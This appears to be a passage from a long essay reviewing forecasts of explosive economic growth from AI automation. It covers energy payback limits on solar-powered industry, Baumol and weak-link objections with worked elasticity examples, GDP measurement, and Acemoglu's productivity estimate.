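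This also helps explain why diminishing returns threaten physical growth less than software progress. A fixed set of computers can improve its own software at an accelerating rate only if each doubling of software quality takes less than one doubling of research effort. Robot factories multiply even without new ideas, so any lasting improvement speeds up their growth. Davidson and MacAskill likewise argue in a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Similarly, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a feedback loop can sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

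Davidson and colleagues calibrate their model with estimates of past returns to research. Growth becomes explosive once machines do 13% of tasks in every sector, according to their summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. The threshold is low mainly because of chips, where returns to research have diminished unusually slowly. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. In an illustrative simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

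The 13% is not a forecast, because the model assumes that the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck, and the economists think such bottlenecks are important. They also find that growth in an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode. The threshold is this low only if chip research keeps yielding gains as it has for sixty years.

More machine researchers may also add less than these models assume. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for ability, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility that research can't be split among ever more workers without losing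 speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that even software research needs computing power for experiments and data for training. Materials research also has to wait for physical tests. A panel that must survive a year outdoors needs either a year of testing or a reliable way to age it faster.

An economy doesn't need infinite growth to double in weeks, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from an explosion in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. Shortening the doubling time from a year to 16 days requires growth to speed up only 23-fold, or between four and five doublings of the growth rate. The condition for acceleration can't show whether technology has that much room to improve, because b might rise steeply as engineers approach physical limits.

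### Energy payback time as a limit on growth

Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought Davidson and Hadshar's shortest doubling times were too short for factories that run on solar panels, because of the energy involved. Binder works through this constraint in Part 4 of his series. Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to deliver the energy it took to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to build and delivers 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if everything else were free and all the energy went into new panels, the system could grow no faster than

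maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

For this panel the limit is 0.1 a day, or a doubling time of 6.9 days.

Current energy systems take around a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them. When Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's large solar farms in his input-output tables, power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry he lists. The whole economy can then grow no faster than 0.48 per year, so power generation nearly sets the limit by itself.

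Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less energy to make each kilogram of material or by using fewer kilograms. Thermodynamics limits the first option because turning ore into metal, or oil into plastic, takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. For most materials, this is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have barely changed that ratio. Copper production wastes more energy because miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and no one has found an easy way to avoid this.

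Using less material would shorten the doubling time much more. Today's silicon panels last about 25 years outdoors, and most of their mass is there for durability. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel has to last only long enough to help build the next panels. Much of the gap between a year and a few days therefore comes from designing panels to last, which makes sense when growth is slow. Engineers could change that design without first producing thousands of times as many panels.

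### A solar power system built to last one year

Binder's panel is a sheet of plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, generate the electricity. Perovskite is a crystalline material that absorbs light very strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell. Nearly all the remaining mass protects these layers or holds them in place.

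A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At 25% efficiency, with a fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring, the panel delivers 40 watts per square metre. Making it takes 4.08 megajoules per square metre, and it generates that much energy in 28 hours.

Running a distant factory at night requires storage and transmission as well as solar panels. A system that stores energy overnight and sends it 1,000 km takes about 10 days to produce as much energy as was used to build it.

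| Component | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days |
| Cables, power converters and transmission line | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days |
| Total | 10.4 days |

The panels contribute more than 28 hours because some energy is lost on the way to the user. For storage, Binder chose batteries that turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, far less than lithium batteries, but take much less energy to build.

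Battery storage slightly shortens the energy payback time at this distance. Without it, the transmission line has to carry the whole midday peak, which takes about two and a half times as much conductor as a steady flow with the same average. Making the batteries takes less energy than making the extra aluminium would. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall to 3.4 days.

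### From payback time to doubling time

A 10.4-day payback time would allow the system to double every 7.2 days if building factories took no energy. But smelters, workshops and trucks do take energy to build, and this matters more when growth is fast. When a factory lasts for decades, the energy used to build it is a negligible part of the energy used to make each product. In an economy that grows at rate g, the average age of capital is 1/g. At 0.1 a day, that is ten days, so the energy used to build a factory is spread over only ten days of output.

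Aluminium smelting is the largest item. Binder's design for a smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and each year it makes aluminium that embodies 62 terajoules. It must therefore run for about 16 days before the energy that has gone into its aluminium equals the energy that went into the cell. Binder calls this the breakeven time. He multiplies each process's contribution to the payback time by its breakeven time and adds up the results for all 36 processes. For the system in the table the sum is 154, in units of days squared, and the growth rate g per day satisfies

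1/g = 10.4 + 154 × g

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. At that rate, the factories add about eight days to the payback time.

Delays lengthen the doubling time further, as they did in Binder's input-output estimates. Binder estimates that with robots and well-organised supply chains, materials for the grid would wait only two or three days on average. Much of that wait is overnight, since a solar field finished at dusk produces nothing until morning. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest furnaces up to five. With these delays, the system takes 16 days to double.

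| Design | Energy payback time | Doubling time from payback alone | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

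Each figure is the shortest doubling time that the energy constraint allows for that design. Factories lengthen the doubling time most for the system with the shortest payback time, by a factor of more than five. Binder finds that doubling times would stay between about ten days and a month even if every step of the supply chain delayed materials by up to 12 more days.

These figures all assume the system uses its whole output to expand. If half the electricity from the 1,000 km system with storage went to other uses, the 13-day figure would rise to about 21 days.

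### How much depends on untested technology

No company makes perovskite tandem panels on a large scale. The best laboratory cells reach 28% efficiency, and Binder's 25% is at the top of the range he expects for full-sized modules. The panels might also fail early, but in a system that doubles every 16 days, only about 2% of them would be more than three months old, so losing all of those would hardly matter.

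The batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Simpler catalysts exist, and using them would lower the share of energy recovered only slightly, from 55% to about 50%.

The factory estimates are more doubtful. Binder used Claude to help design the solar power system, work out the lightest factory for each process and estimate how long each would take to build. He found that, relative to what they process, most of these factories would take between one-sixth and all of the energy needed to build their nearest present-day equivalents. When he repeated the calculation with the capital that today's industries use, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, before accounting for delays.

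The construction times look especially optimistic. In Part 3 Binder thought that robot crews could finish structures in three to six months, but here he assumes that most factories take two to three weeks. By his formula, the doubling time for the 1,000 km system with storage rises from 16 days to about 24 if construction takes three months, and to about 33 if it takes six. If construction takes six months and factories are as heavy as today's, the doubling time is roughly two months. The conclusion that energy systems could double in weeks is therefore fairly robust, although the exact figure of 16 days is not.

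### Robots, chips and the rest of the economy

An economy's industries all have to grow together, so the economy can't double every 16 days just because its power supply can. In Binder's tables, the slowest industry with today's fuels is oil and gas. Its own payback time would let it double every four weeks, but the economy as a whole takes more than seven months. If energy were entirely free, the economy would still take five and a half months to double.

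The solar calculation is stricter than the one for oil and gas because it includes the energy needed to build the factories. But it measures everything in energy, so a machine tool that takes months but little energy to build barely affects the result.

Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains and are harder to analyse from physical principles, and he gives no comparable limit for them. Advanced chips, for example, take about 90 days to make, according to his Part 3 estimates. In an economy that doubles every 16 days, chips finished today would have been started when the economy was a fiftieth of its present size. Either chip plants would have to be enormous relative to the rest of the economy, or engineers would have to shorten the production cycle drastically.

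More efficient chips would help because each robot would need fewer of them. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate that the current type of chip could eventually do about 200 times as much computing per unit of energy. The estimate doesn't show how quickly a chip plant could build another, which is what the doubling time depends on.

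### Algae, nanotechnology and the return to flies and rats

The fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae double every couple of hours on sunlight, about a hundred times faster than most of Binder's systems. He doesn't think anything like them could power an economy, because they can't generate electricity, hold a stable shape on a large scale or move energy over long distances. A cell about a thousandth of a millimetre across uses energy where it captures it, so it needs none of the cables, towers and converters that account for almost two-thirds of the payback time of the 1,000 km system with storage.

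Binder's estimate leaves out nanotechnology, meaning machines that build atom by atom, but he argues that these machines would face many of the same energy and material requirements. Both the energy a battery can hold and the energy needed to make it depend on the strength of chemical bonds. A power line needs enough metal to carry its current, however small the machines that make it. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would therefore still take weeks to double.

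An AI-driven economy could grow faster if it did all its work where the sunlight fell. The thickness of the solar panels would then limit its growth rate, and Binder can't rule out that energy production would double in several days. This is close to the fly's growth rate, and it requires machines to operate much as organisms do, using energy near where they collect it. Energy calculations can't show whether such machines could also make everything an economy needs.

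Binder's range of 9 to 23 days falls between the fruit fly's two to four days and the Norway rat's 46. The power system doubles more slowly than flies mainly because its growth requires building smelters and power lines, while flies find their food ready-made. It can double faster than rats because a panel starts generating power the morning after robots unroll it, whereas a rat takes about three months to start breeding.

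These causes have little to do with each other, so the agreement is partly luck. Sending the power 3,000 km instead of 1,000 would raise the payback time with storage to 28 days, and the doubling time would then be at least 20 days even if factories took nothing to build. Still, Binder's estimate supports Davidson and Hadshar's guess of days or weeks better than animal growth rates do, because it starts from materials and machines that an industrial economy could use. But it supports the guess only for energy, and only once engineers have made the new designs work.

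## The objection that scarce inputs hold back total output

A hospital with a thousand times as many scanners but the same number of nurses would not treat a thousand times as many patients. Many economists expect a similar limit in an AI-driven economy. They accept that AI could become very capable and machines very numerous, but they think a shortage of some other input would make total output grow much more slowly than the number of machines. If they are right, a forecast based on biological growth rates could be accurate for the number of machines but far too high for total output.

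### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's day, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise leave for better-paid work, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending, so they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

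In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman named Baumol effects as the biggest group of economists' objections to explosive growth. Farming is an example. Better farming made people much richer when they spent most of their income on food, but food is now so cheap in rich countries that doubling farm productivity again would add little.

The slow activity can be one that machines are able to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical think-tank essay, gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn about $17 an hour, several times the average wage in India, because richer customers still pay for a person to do it.

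*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of necessary tasks, in which the scarcest task is the weak link. Even an infinite amount of another task leaves total output finite, because the weak link limits how much the other tasks can contribute.

How tightly a scarce input limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For machine and human work, it is the percentage by which the ratio of machine work to human work rises when machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work. When the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more of the cheaper input that its share of spending grows. When it is below 1, that share shrinks, and output can't grow far without more of the scarce input.

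### A worked case

Suppose machines supply 90% of the inputs to production, measured by cost, and something that nobody can multiply supplies the other 10%. Let M be the amount of machine input and S the amount of the scarce input, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of σ, the usual formula is

output = (0.9 × M^ρ + 0.1 × S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

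output = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/S)

The table shows what happens if machines double every year and S stays at 1.

| Year | Machines | Output | Growth during the year | Share of income going to the scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 22% | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 0.9% | 99% |

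Output never reaches ten times its starting level, however many machines there are. The last column shows the cost disease, with the scarce input's share of income rising from a tenth at the start to nearly all of it after ten years.

Yet this economy grows faster than 30% a year for four years, which meets the usual definition of explosive growth. A scarce input that accounts for a tenth of costs therefore makes the explosion short here but doesn't prevent it. Faster copying would make it even shorter. If machines doubled every 46 days, as Norway rats do, output would rise 7.8-fold in less than eight months and then almost stop growing. The doubling time taken from biology affects how soon the economy approaches its ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is.

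### How high the ceiling is

If f is the scarce input's initial share of costs, the ceiling on output is

ceiling = (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The objection assumes that the amount of the scarce input stays fixed. That is too pessimistic when the scarce input is human labour, because people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and calculate how much such moves raise the ceiling on output. If machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and everyone moves to the other 10%, those tasks get ten times as much labour and the ceiling is ten times as high.

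| Elasticity | Ceiling if the scarce input is fixed | Ceiling if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | About 215-fold | About 2,150-fold |
| 1 or more | None | None |

A 100-fold increase needs to happen within about 17 years to average 30% a year, and a tenfold increase within about nine.

Economists disagree about the size of this elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that favours 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because the measured figure also reflects firms switching tasks from people to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. They calculate that an elasticity would have to be below about one-third to prevent massive increases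 in output. They think a value that low is probably outside the plausible range, but the value Jones and Tonetti use is just below one-third.

Jones and Tonetti also report that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern. But for most of that time computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, and machines that can do nearly everything might replace other inputs more easily. None of the estimates comes from an economy in which one input grew a thousandfold while AI took over most human work, so applying any of them to such an economy is a guess.

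### Models in which machines take over tasks gradually

The worked case assumes that the scarce tasks stay scarce forever. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in 2019 what happens if machines keep taking over more of them. Trammell and Korinek (2023) present a simplified version in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economists' models. In it, production consists of a great many equally important tasks. Machines or people can do some of them, and only people can do the rest.

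Once machines are plentiful, the tasks that only people can do limit output. Each time firms automate half of those tasks, twice as many people can work on each remaining one, and output quadruples if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At that elasticity, automating 1% of the remaining tasks every year makes output grow by about 2% a year, close to the long-run growth of income per person in the US. For output to grow by 30% a year, firms would have to automate about 12% of the remaining tasks every year.

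This model can therefore produce steady, ordinary growth even when machines do almost everything. Growth depends on how quickly machines learn new tasks, and copying existing machines faster adds very little.

Jones and Tonetti find evidence for this in American data since 1950. They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81% by 2023, and that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving at that pace but had taken over no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of the share of tasks done by machines "heroic", and it is shaky because it comes from asking ChatGPT's research tool.

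They then ask how much richer the US would be if some tasks became infinitely cheap today. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%.

The 18% gain is calculated as if output in every other task stayed the same, but office workers would presumably look for other jobs. If they doubled the labour available for physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. That is still far from the twelvefold increase that Davidson and Hadshar estimate for their first stage, when AI systems direct human workers, though they also assume that the workers become much more productive.

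### What happens when the last weak links go

Jones and Tonetti run two simulations of future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result means only that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in both simulations eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

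These forecasts show slow growth mainly because automation proceeds slowly in them. They don't imply that a fully automated economy would grow slowly, because once machines can do every task, output in the model grows with the stock of machines, as Shulman expects. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that faster growth requires AI to remove the vast majority of weak links, "which delays the large gains". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do the last and hardest tasks.

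Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives several reasons this could happen sooner than in the simulations. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve all tasks together, but companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the tasks that held back the rest. The model also has no separate stock of AI workers that investors could expand, and no way for AI to improve itself faster than it improves other technology. Coey admits that suggesting these extensions is much easier than building them.

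Bayesian Investor, responding to the same paper in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives Jones and Tonetti's fastest growth rate for that year as 13%, but their March draft gives nearly 10%, so the numbers may still be changing.

Weak links also make output jump more when the last tasks are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if tasks can't easily replace each other, the last ones to be automated are the most valuable, because automating them removes the limit on the rest. In the worked case, output after ten years is 9.9 times its starting level, although there are 1,024 times as many machines. If machines could then do the scarce tasks as well as they do the others, and were spread evenly over all tasks, output would jump to about 920 times its starting level. The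 lower the elasticity, the longer growth stays slow and the larger the jump at the end.

### Automating production or only research

Economists also disagree about which tasks matter most. Trammell and Korinek compare an economy that automates production with one that automates only research. If machines can replace workers completely in production, output eventually grows as fast as the machines multiply, even if technology never improves.

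The effect of automating only research is much less certain, because machines can't offset diminishing returns to research forever if production still needs human workers. In Trammell and Korinek's model, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if technology doubles with every three doublings of research effort and the population grows at 1% a year.

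The first years could be faster. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months. Because returns to research on chips and software have been unusually good, automating that research alone might lead to explosive growth.

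Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would make growth explosive on its own only under certain conditions. Research may be hard to split among ever more workers, and companies may invest less in new products if competitors will soon make those products obsolete. Automated research could still hasten full automation by helping engineers build better robots.

Their survey also covers a case in which machines can replace workers in making more machines, but not in making consumer goods. The stock of machines could then multiply like an animal population, doubling every year, while consumption grew much more slowly. If machines account for a third of the inputs to consumer goods and the elasticity is 1, doubling the machines every year raises consumption by 26% a year. With a lower elasticity, consumption growth eventually falls to the rate at which workers become more productive.

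### Land and energy

Full automation removes the shortage of workers but not of land, minerals or energy. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that this share isn't clearly rising. With a share of 5% and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling everything except natural resources raises output by 93%, so the shortage hardly matters at first.

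The objection about scarce inputs matters more in the long run. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* objects that models like Shulman's depend on output fully doubling when capital doubles. If output rises by even slightly less, growth from capital alone eventually fades. That is correct for growth that goes on forever, but a few dozen doublings would be enough to transform the economy. Even if capital alone can't sustain growth, automation increases the effect of each improvement in technology on output. In Trammell and Korinek's model, technology that improves by 1% a year supports output growth of about 1.5% a year today. After full automation it would support about 20%, because each improvement would lead to more machines, which would produce more output, including still more machines.

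With an elasticity below 1, natural resources would take a rising share of income and could stop growth altogether. But Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold without using any resource more efficiently, which leaves room for more than a decade of explosive growth. They base this on how little land and energy people use now. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and people use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun (less than a five-thousandth, according to Trammell and Korinek). Binder's estimates suggest that poorer ores would slow growth only slightly, though he is less certain about chips.

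### Work that takes calendar time

Shulman considers time the most interesting candidate for a real bottleneck. Like pregnancy, some industrial steps, such as growing a crystal or cooling hot metal, might take a fixed amount of time however many resources are added. He compares this with the limit of about 4% a year on human population growth, which hardly mattered when technology took a thousand years to double productivity but does matter now.

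He has not found a process that would stop fast growth. Engineers could grow many crystals at once or use another material. Researchers could run thousands of experiments in parallel and replace some of them with simulations. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already does work that once required long experiments.

Growing many crystals at once does not fully answer the objection, because each crystal still takes as long to grow. A ten-day wait hardly matters in an economy that doubles every year, but it matters a great deal in one that doubles every ten days. The production cycle for advanced chips raises the same problem.

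Waiting time is also a stronger objection to rapid invention than to rapid copying. A factory can copy a tested design as fast as its machines allow, but a new medicine may need years of testing in people. An economy could therefore have plenty of machines but not yet have the technology that would let them multiply as fast as flies do.

### Services people want from people

People may also want other people to do certain jobs, however good the machines are. Chess programs play better than any human, but fans still watch human tournaments. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as other possible examples. Full automation doesn't remove this kind of scarcity, because a robot can't supply a service whose value depends on a human providing it.

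Shulman doubts that such services would matter much. He responds to the claim that nobody will ever want a robot nanny by considering what parents want. A robot could be available day and night, would never get tired or lose its temper, and could draw on experience with millions of children and provide expert medical care in an emergency. He thinks most parents would prefer a robot nanny once they had seriously imagined it, and that people who say otherwise are picturing today's machines.

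He also argues that if everyone is rich and incomes are fairly equal, you would have to work about an hour to pay for an hour of someone else's time. Few people would spend all day looking after a stranger's children to pay a stranger to look after theirs. He notes that billionaires could already pay one another to wait at table but don't.

This argument depends on incomes being fairly equal. If a few people owned most of the machines, they could hire large numbers of people who owned none, and a large share of spending could then go to human labor. Since the number of people would hardly grow, their labor would be the kind of fixed input that holds down growth in the worked case.

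Shulman also argues that such a sector could dominate the economy only after everything else had grown enormously. Suppose something that can't be multiplied goes from 1% of the economy to 99%. Other goods would have to increase by a factor of thousands, and he thinks people would be at least a hundred times better off. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives nearly the same result, a 99-fold rise in output. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, output could rise at most about sevenfold. To argue that such a bottleneck is implausible, Shulman imagines a society that cares only about seeing the original *Mona Lisa* and wouldn't give up an hour with it for a palace the size of a planet. The example is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.3 and 0.5.

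Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of today's tasks. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks that they use, about 0.7, output could grow by a factor of 3,000 to 36,000. Even if the share were 25% and the elasticity one-third, output could grow eightfold, assuming that workers moved into the jobs where customers wanted a human.

### Whether full automation answers the objection

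Shulman thinks many Baumol arguments implicitly contradict the assumption that AI can do everything people can. For example, someone may grant that assumption, then object that companies will still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs. But people do those jobs, so the assumed AI could do them too. He says several capable economists changed their minds after noticing they had been picturing AI with today's limitations.

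People may keep inventing new kinds of work, as they did with web development and data science. But Trammell and Korinek argue that people do new jobs with the same mental and physical abilities as old ones. Once machines have all those abilities, they can do the new jobs too.

This reply works against any objection that depends on a task only people can do, because full automation by definition leaves no such task. It doesn't work against objections based on shortages of land or time, or on a preference for human company, and it doesn't show how likely full automation is. Even if machines did 95% of tasks, output could reach at most 3.6 times its starting level, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and no extra labour for the remaining 5%.

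### How Erdil and Besiroglu weigh the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to rule out growth of 30% a year, assuming AI can do most or all of the work people do.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Shortage of land, energy or slow-growing capital | Unlikely |
| Slow automation of the remaining tasks | Unlikely |
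| Difficulty of getting AI to do what people want | Unlikely |
| Growth that official statistics fail to show | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely |

Despite these verdicts, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is only "about as likely as not" if such AI arrives. The two views are compatible because even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be large. If five independent objections each had a 13% chance of being right, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are not independent, since several depend on the same elasticity, so the combined risk is smaller than this calculation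 suggests.

Their case for explosive growth doesn't rely on better technology. They estimate that in 2023 the computing needed to match one human worker cost about $15,000, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. At that price, reinvesting a fifth of output in AI workers and other capital would be enough for 30% growth. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 computing prices.

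One analysis of shortages of land, energy and capital starts from how often new bottlenecks appeared as growth sped up in the past, which suggests a 40% chance that one appears before growth is ten times faster. It lowers this estimate after looking at actual resources. It also cites China, which has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so capital would need to grow only about twice as fast as it has before. This supports growth of 30% a year better than it supports monthly doublings, which are far faster than any growth in economic history.

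### Counting machines and measuring GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of total output, adds up goods at the prices people pay for them. When a good becomes plentiful and its price collapses, further increases in its quantity add less and less to GDP. This doesn't happen when biologists measure a fly population, because they count every fly equally.

Suppose an economy spends $10 a year on machines and $90 on haircuts at $1 each. The number of machines it makes each year then doubles 20 times, roughly a millionfold increase, while the number of haircuts stays the same. Statisticians in most rich countries annually update the prices they use to calculate GDP growth, so that growth depends on how the price of a machine changes.

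| Price of a machine each time output doubles | Spending on machines after one doubling | Rise in real GDP after 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $20 | About 100,000-fold |
| Halves | $10 | 4-fold |
| Falls to a quarter | $5 | 11% |

In the second case, machines remain a tenth of all spending, so each doubling of machines adds about 7% to GDP. In the third case, where the elasticity is 0.5, machines soon become so cheap that making more of them adds almost nothing to GDP.

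Something like this has happened with computers. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times as productive. But if robots learned to cut hair, the economy could make more haircuts along with more machines, and the machines would keep much of their value. Output stalls and the price of machines collapses for the same reason, which is that machines can't replace whatever is scarce.

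Statisticians could also get the numbers wrong, for example by adding new products too late or surveying prices too rarely in a fast-changing economy. Erdil and Besiroglu think errors large enough to hide explosive growth are unlikely. One study they cite found that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

To turn a biological anchor into a growth rate for GDP, one needs to know the share of income that machines earn. When the other inputs are constant,

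growth rate of GDP = machines' share of income × growth rate of machines

Machines that doubled as fast as Norway rats would grow at a continuous rate of 5.5 a year. If they earned 5% of income, GDP would at first grow by about 32% a year (a continuous rate of 0.28). If the elasticity of substitution between machines and other inputs were below 1, the machines' share of income would shrink as they multiplied, and GDP growth would soon fade. Biological growth rates can't be used to predict that share.

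An anchor measured in mass is more useful for estimating physical quantities, such as the number of robots or the steel and energy they would need, than for estimating GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if a human preference for human services held GDP back. A country could then have a thousand times as many robots as its neighbour but a GDP only a few times as large.

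## The objection that AI will not do most cognitive work

The argument for very fast growth assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work production needs. Many economists don't expect anything close to that in the period they forecast, so they rarely consider how fast machines could copy themselves. They estimate how much today's AI, or something a little better, will save on today's tasks, and usually find that it adds about a percentage point or less to annual growth.

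### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, gives one of the lowest and most widely cited estimates of AI's effect on productivity. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises productivity in the whole economy by those tasks' share of the economy times the average cost saving.

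| Input | Value | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | Ratings of what GPT-4 and software built on it could speed up |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | Two experiments with early language models |
| Labour's share of the tasks' total cost | About 53% | Industry accounts |

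0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would therefore rise by about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. With some extra investment, GDP would rise by roughly 1%. Acemoglu lowers the productivity figure to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge, such as drafting short documents. He expects smaller savings on work like diagnosing an unusual illness, where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

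The first three inputs reflect the AI of 2023 or earlier. In one of the two experiments, people wrote with the first version of ChatGPT, and in the other, customer-support workers used an even older model. Binder fairly complains that the calculation essentially holds AI capabilities at their 2023 level for ten years.

Other economists get larger gains from similar methods. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* follows Acemoglu's approach but estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, almost twice his figure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several more estimates, including Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The top of that range is nearly 20 times Acemoglu's estimate of extra growth, but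 it would only raise growth from about 2% a year to a little over 3%.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. For example, he sets aside AI's effect on scientific research because he thinks large advances of that sort are unlikely within ten years.

A deeper limitation is that the formula counts savings on the work people do now and has no term for robots that build more robots. If AI could do every task in the economy and cut labour costs to zero, the first three inputs would all be 100%, and the formula would give a gain of 53%, or about 4% a year over the decade. Better inputs would improve its forecast for the next few years, but no inputs could make it predict an industrial explosion, so its results can't be evidence against one.

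### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

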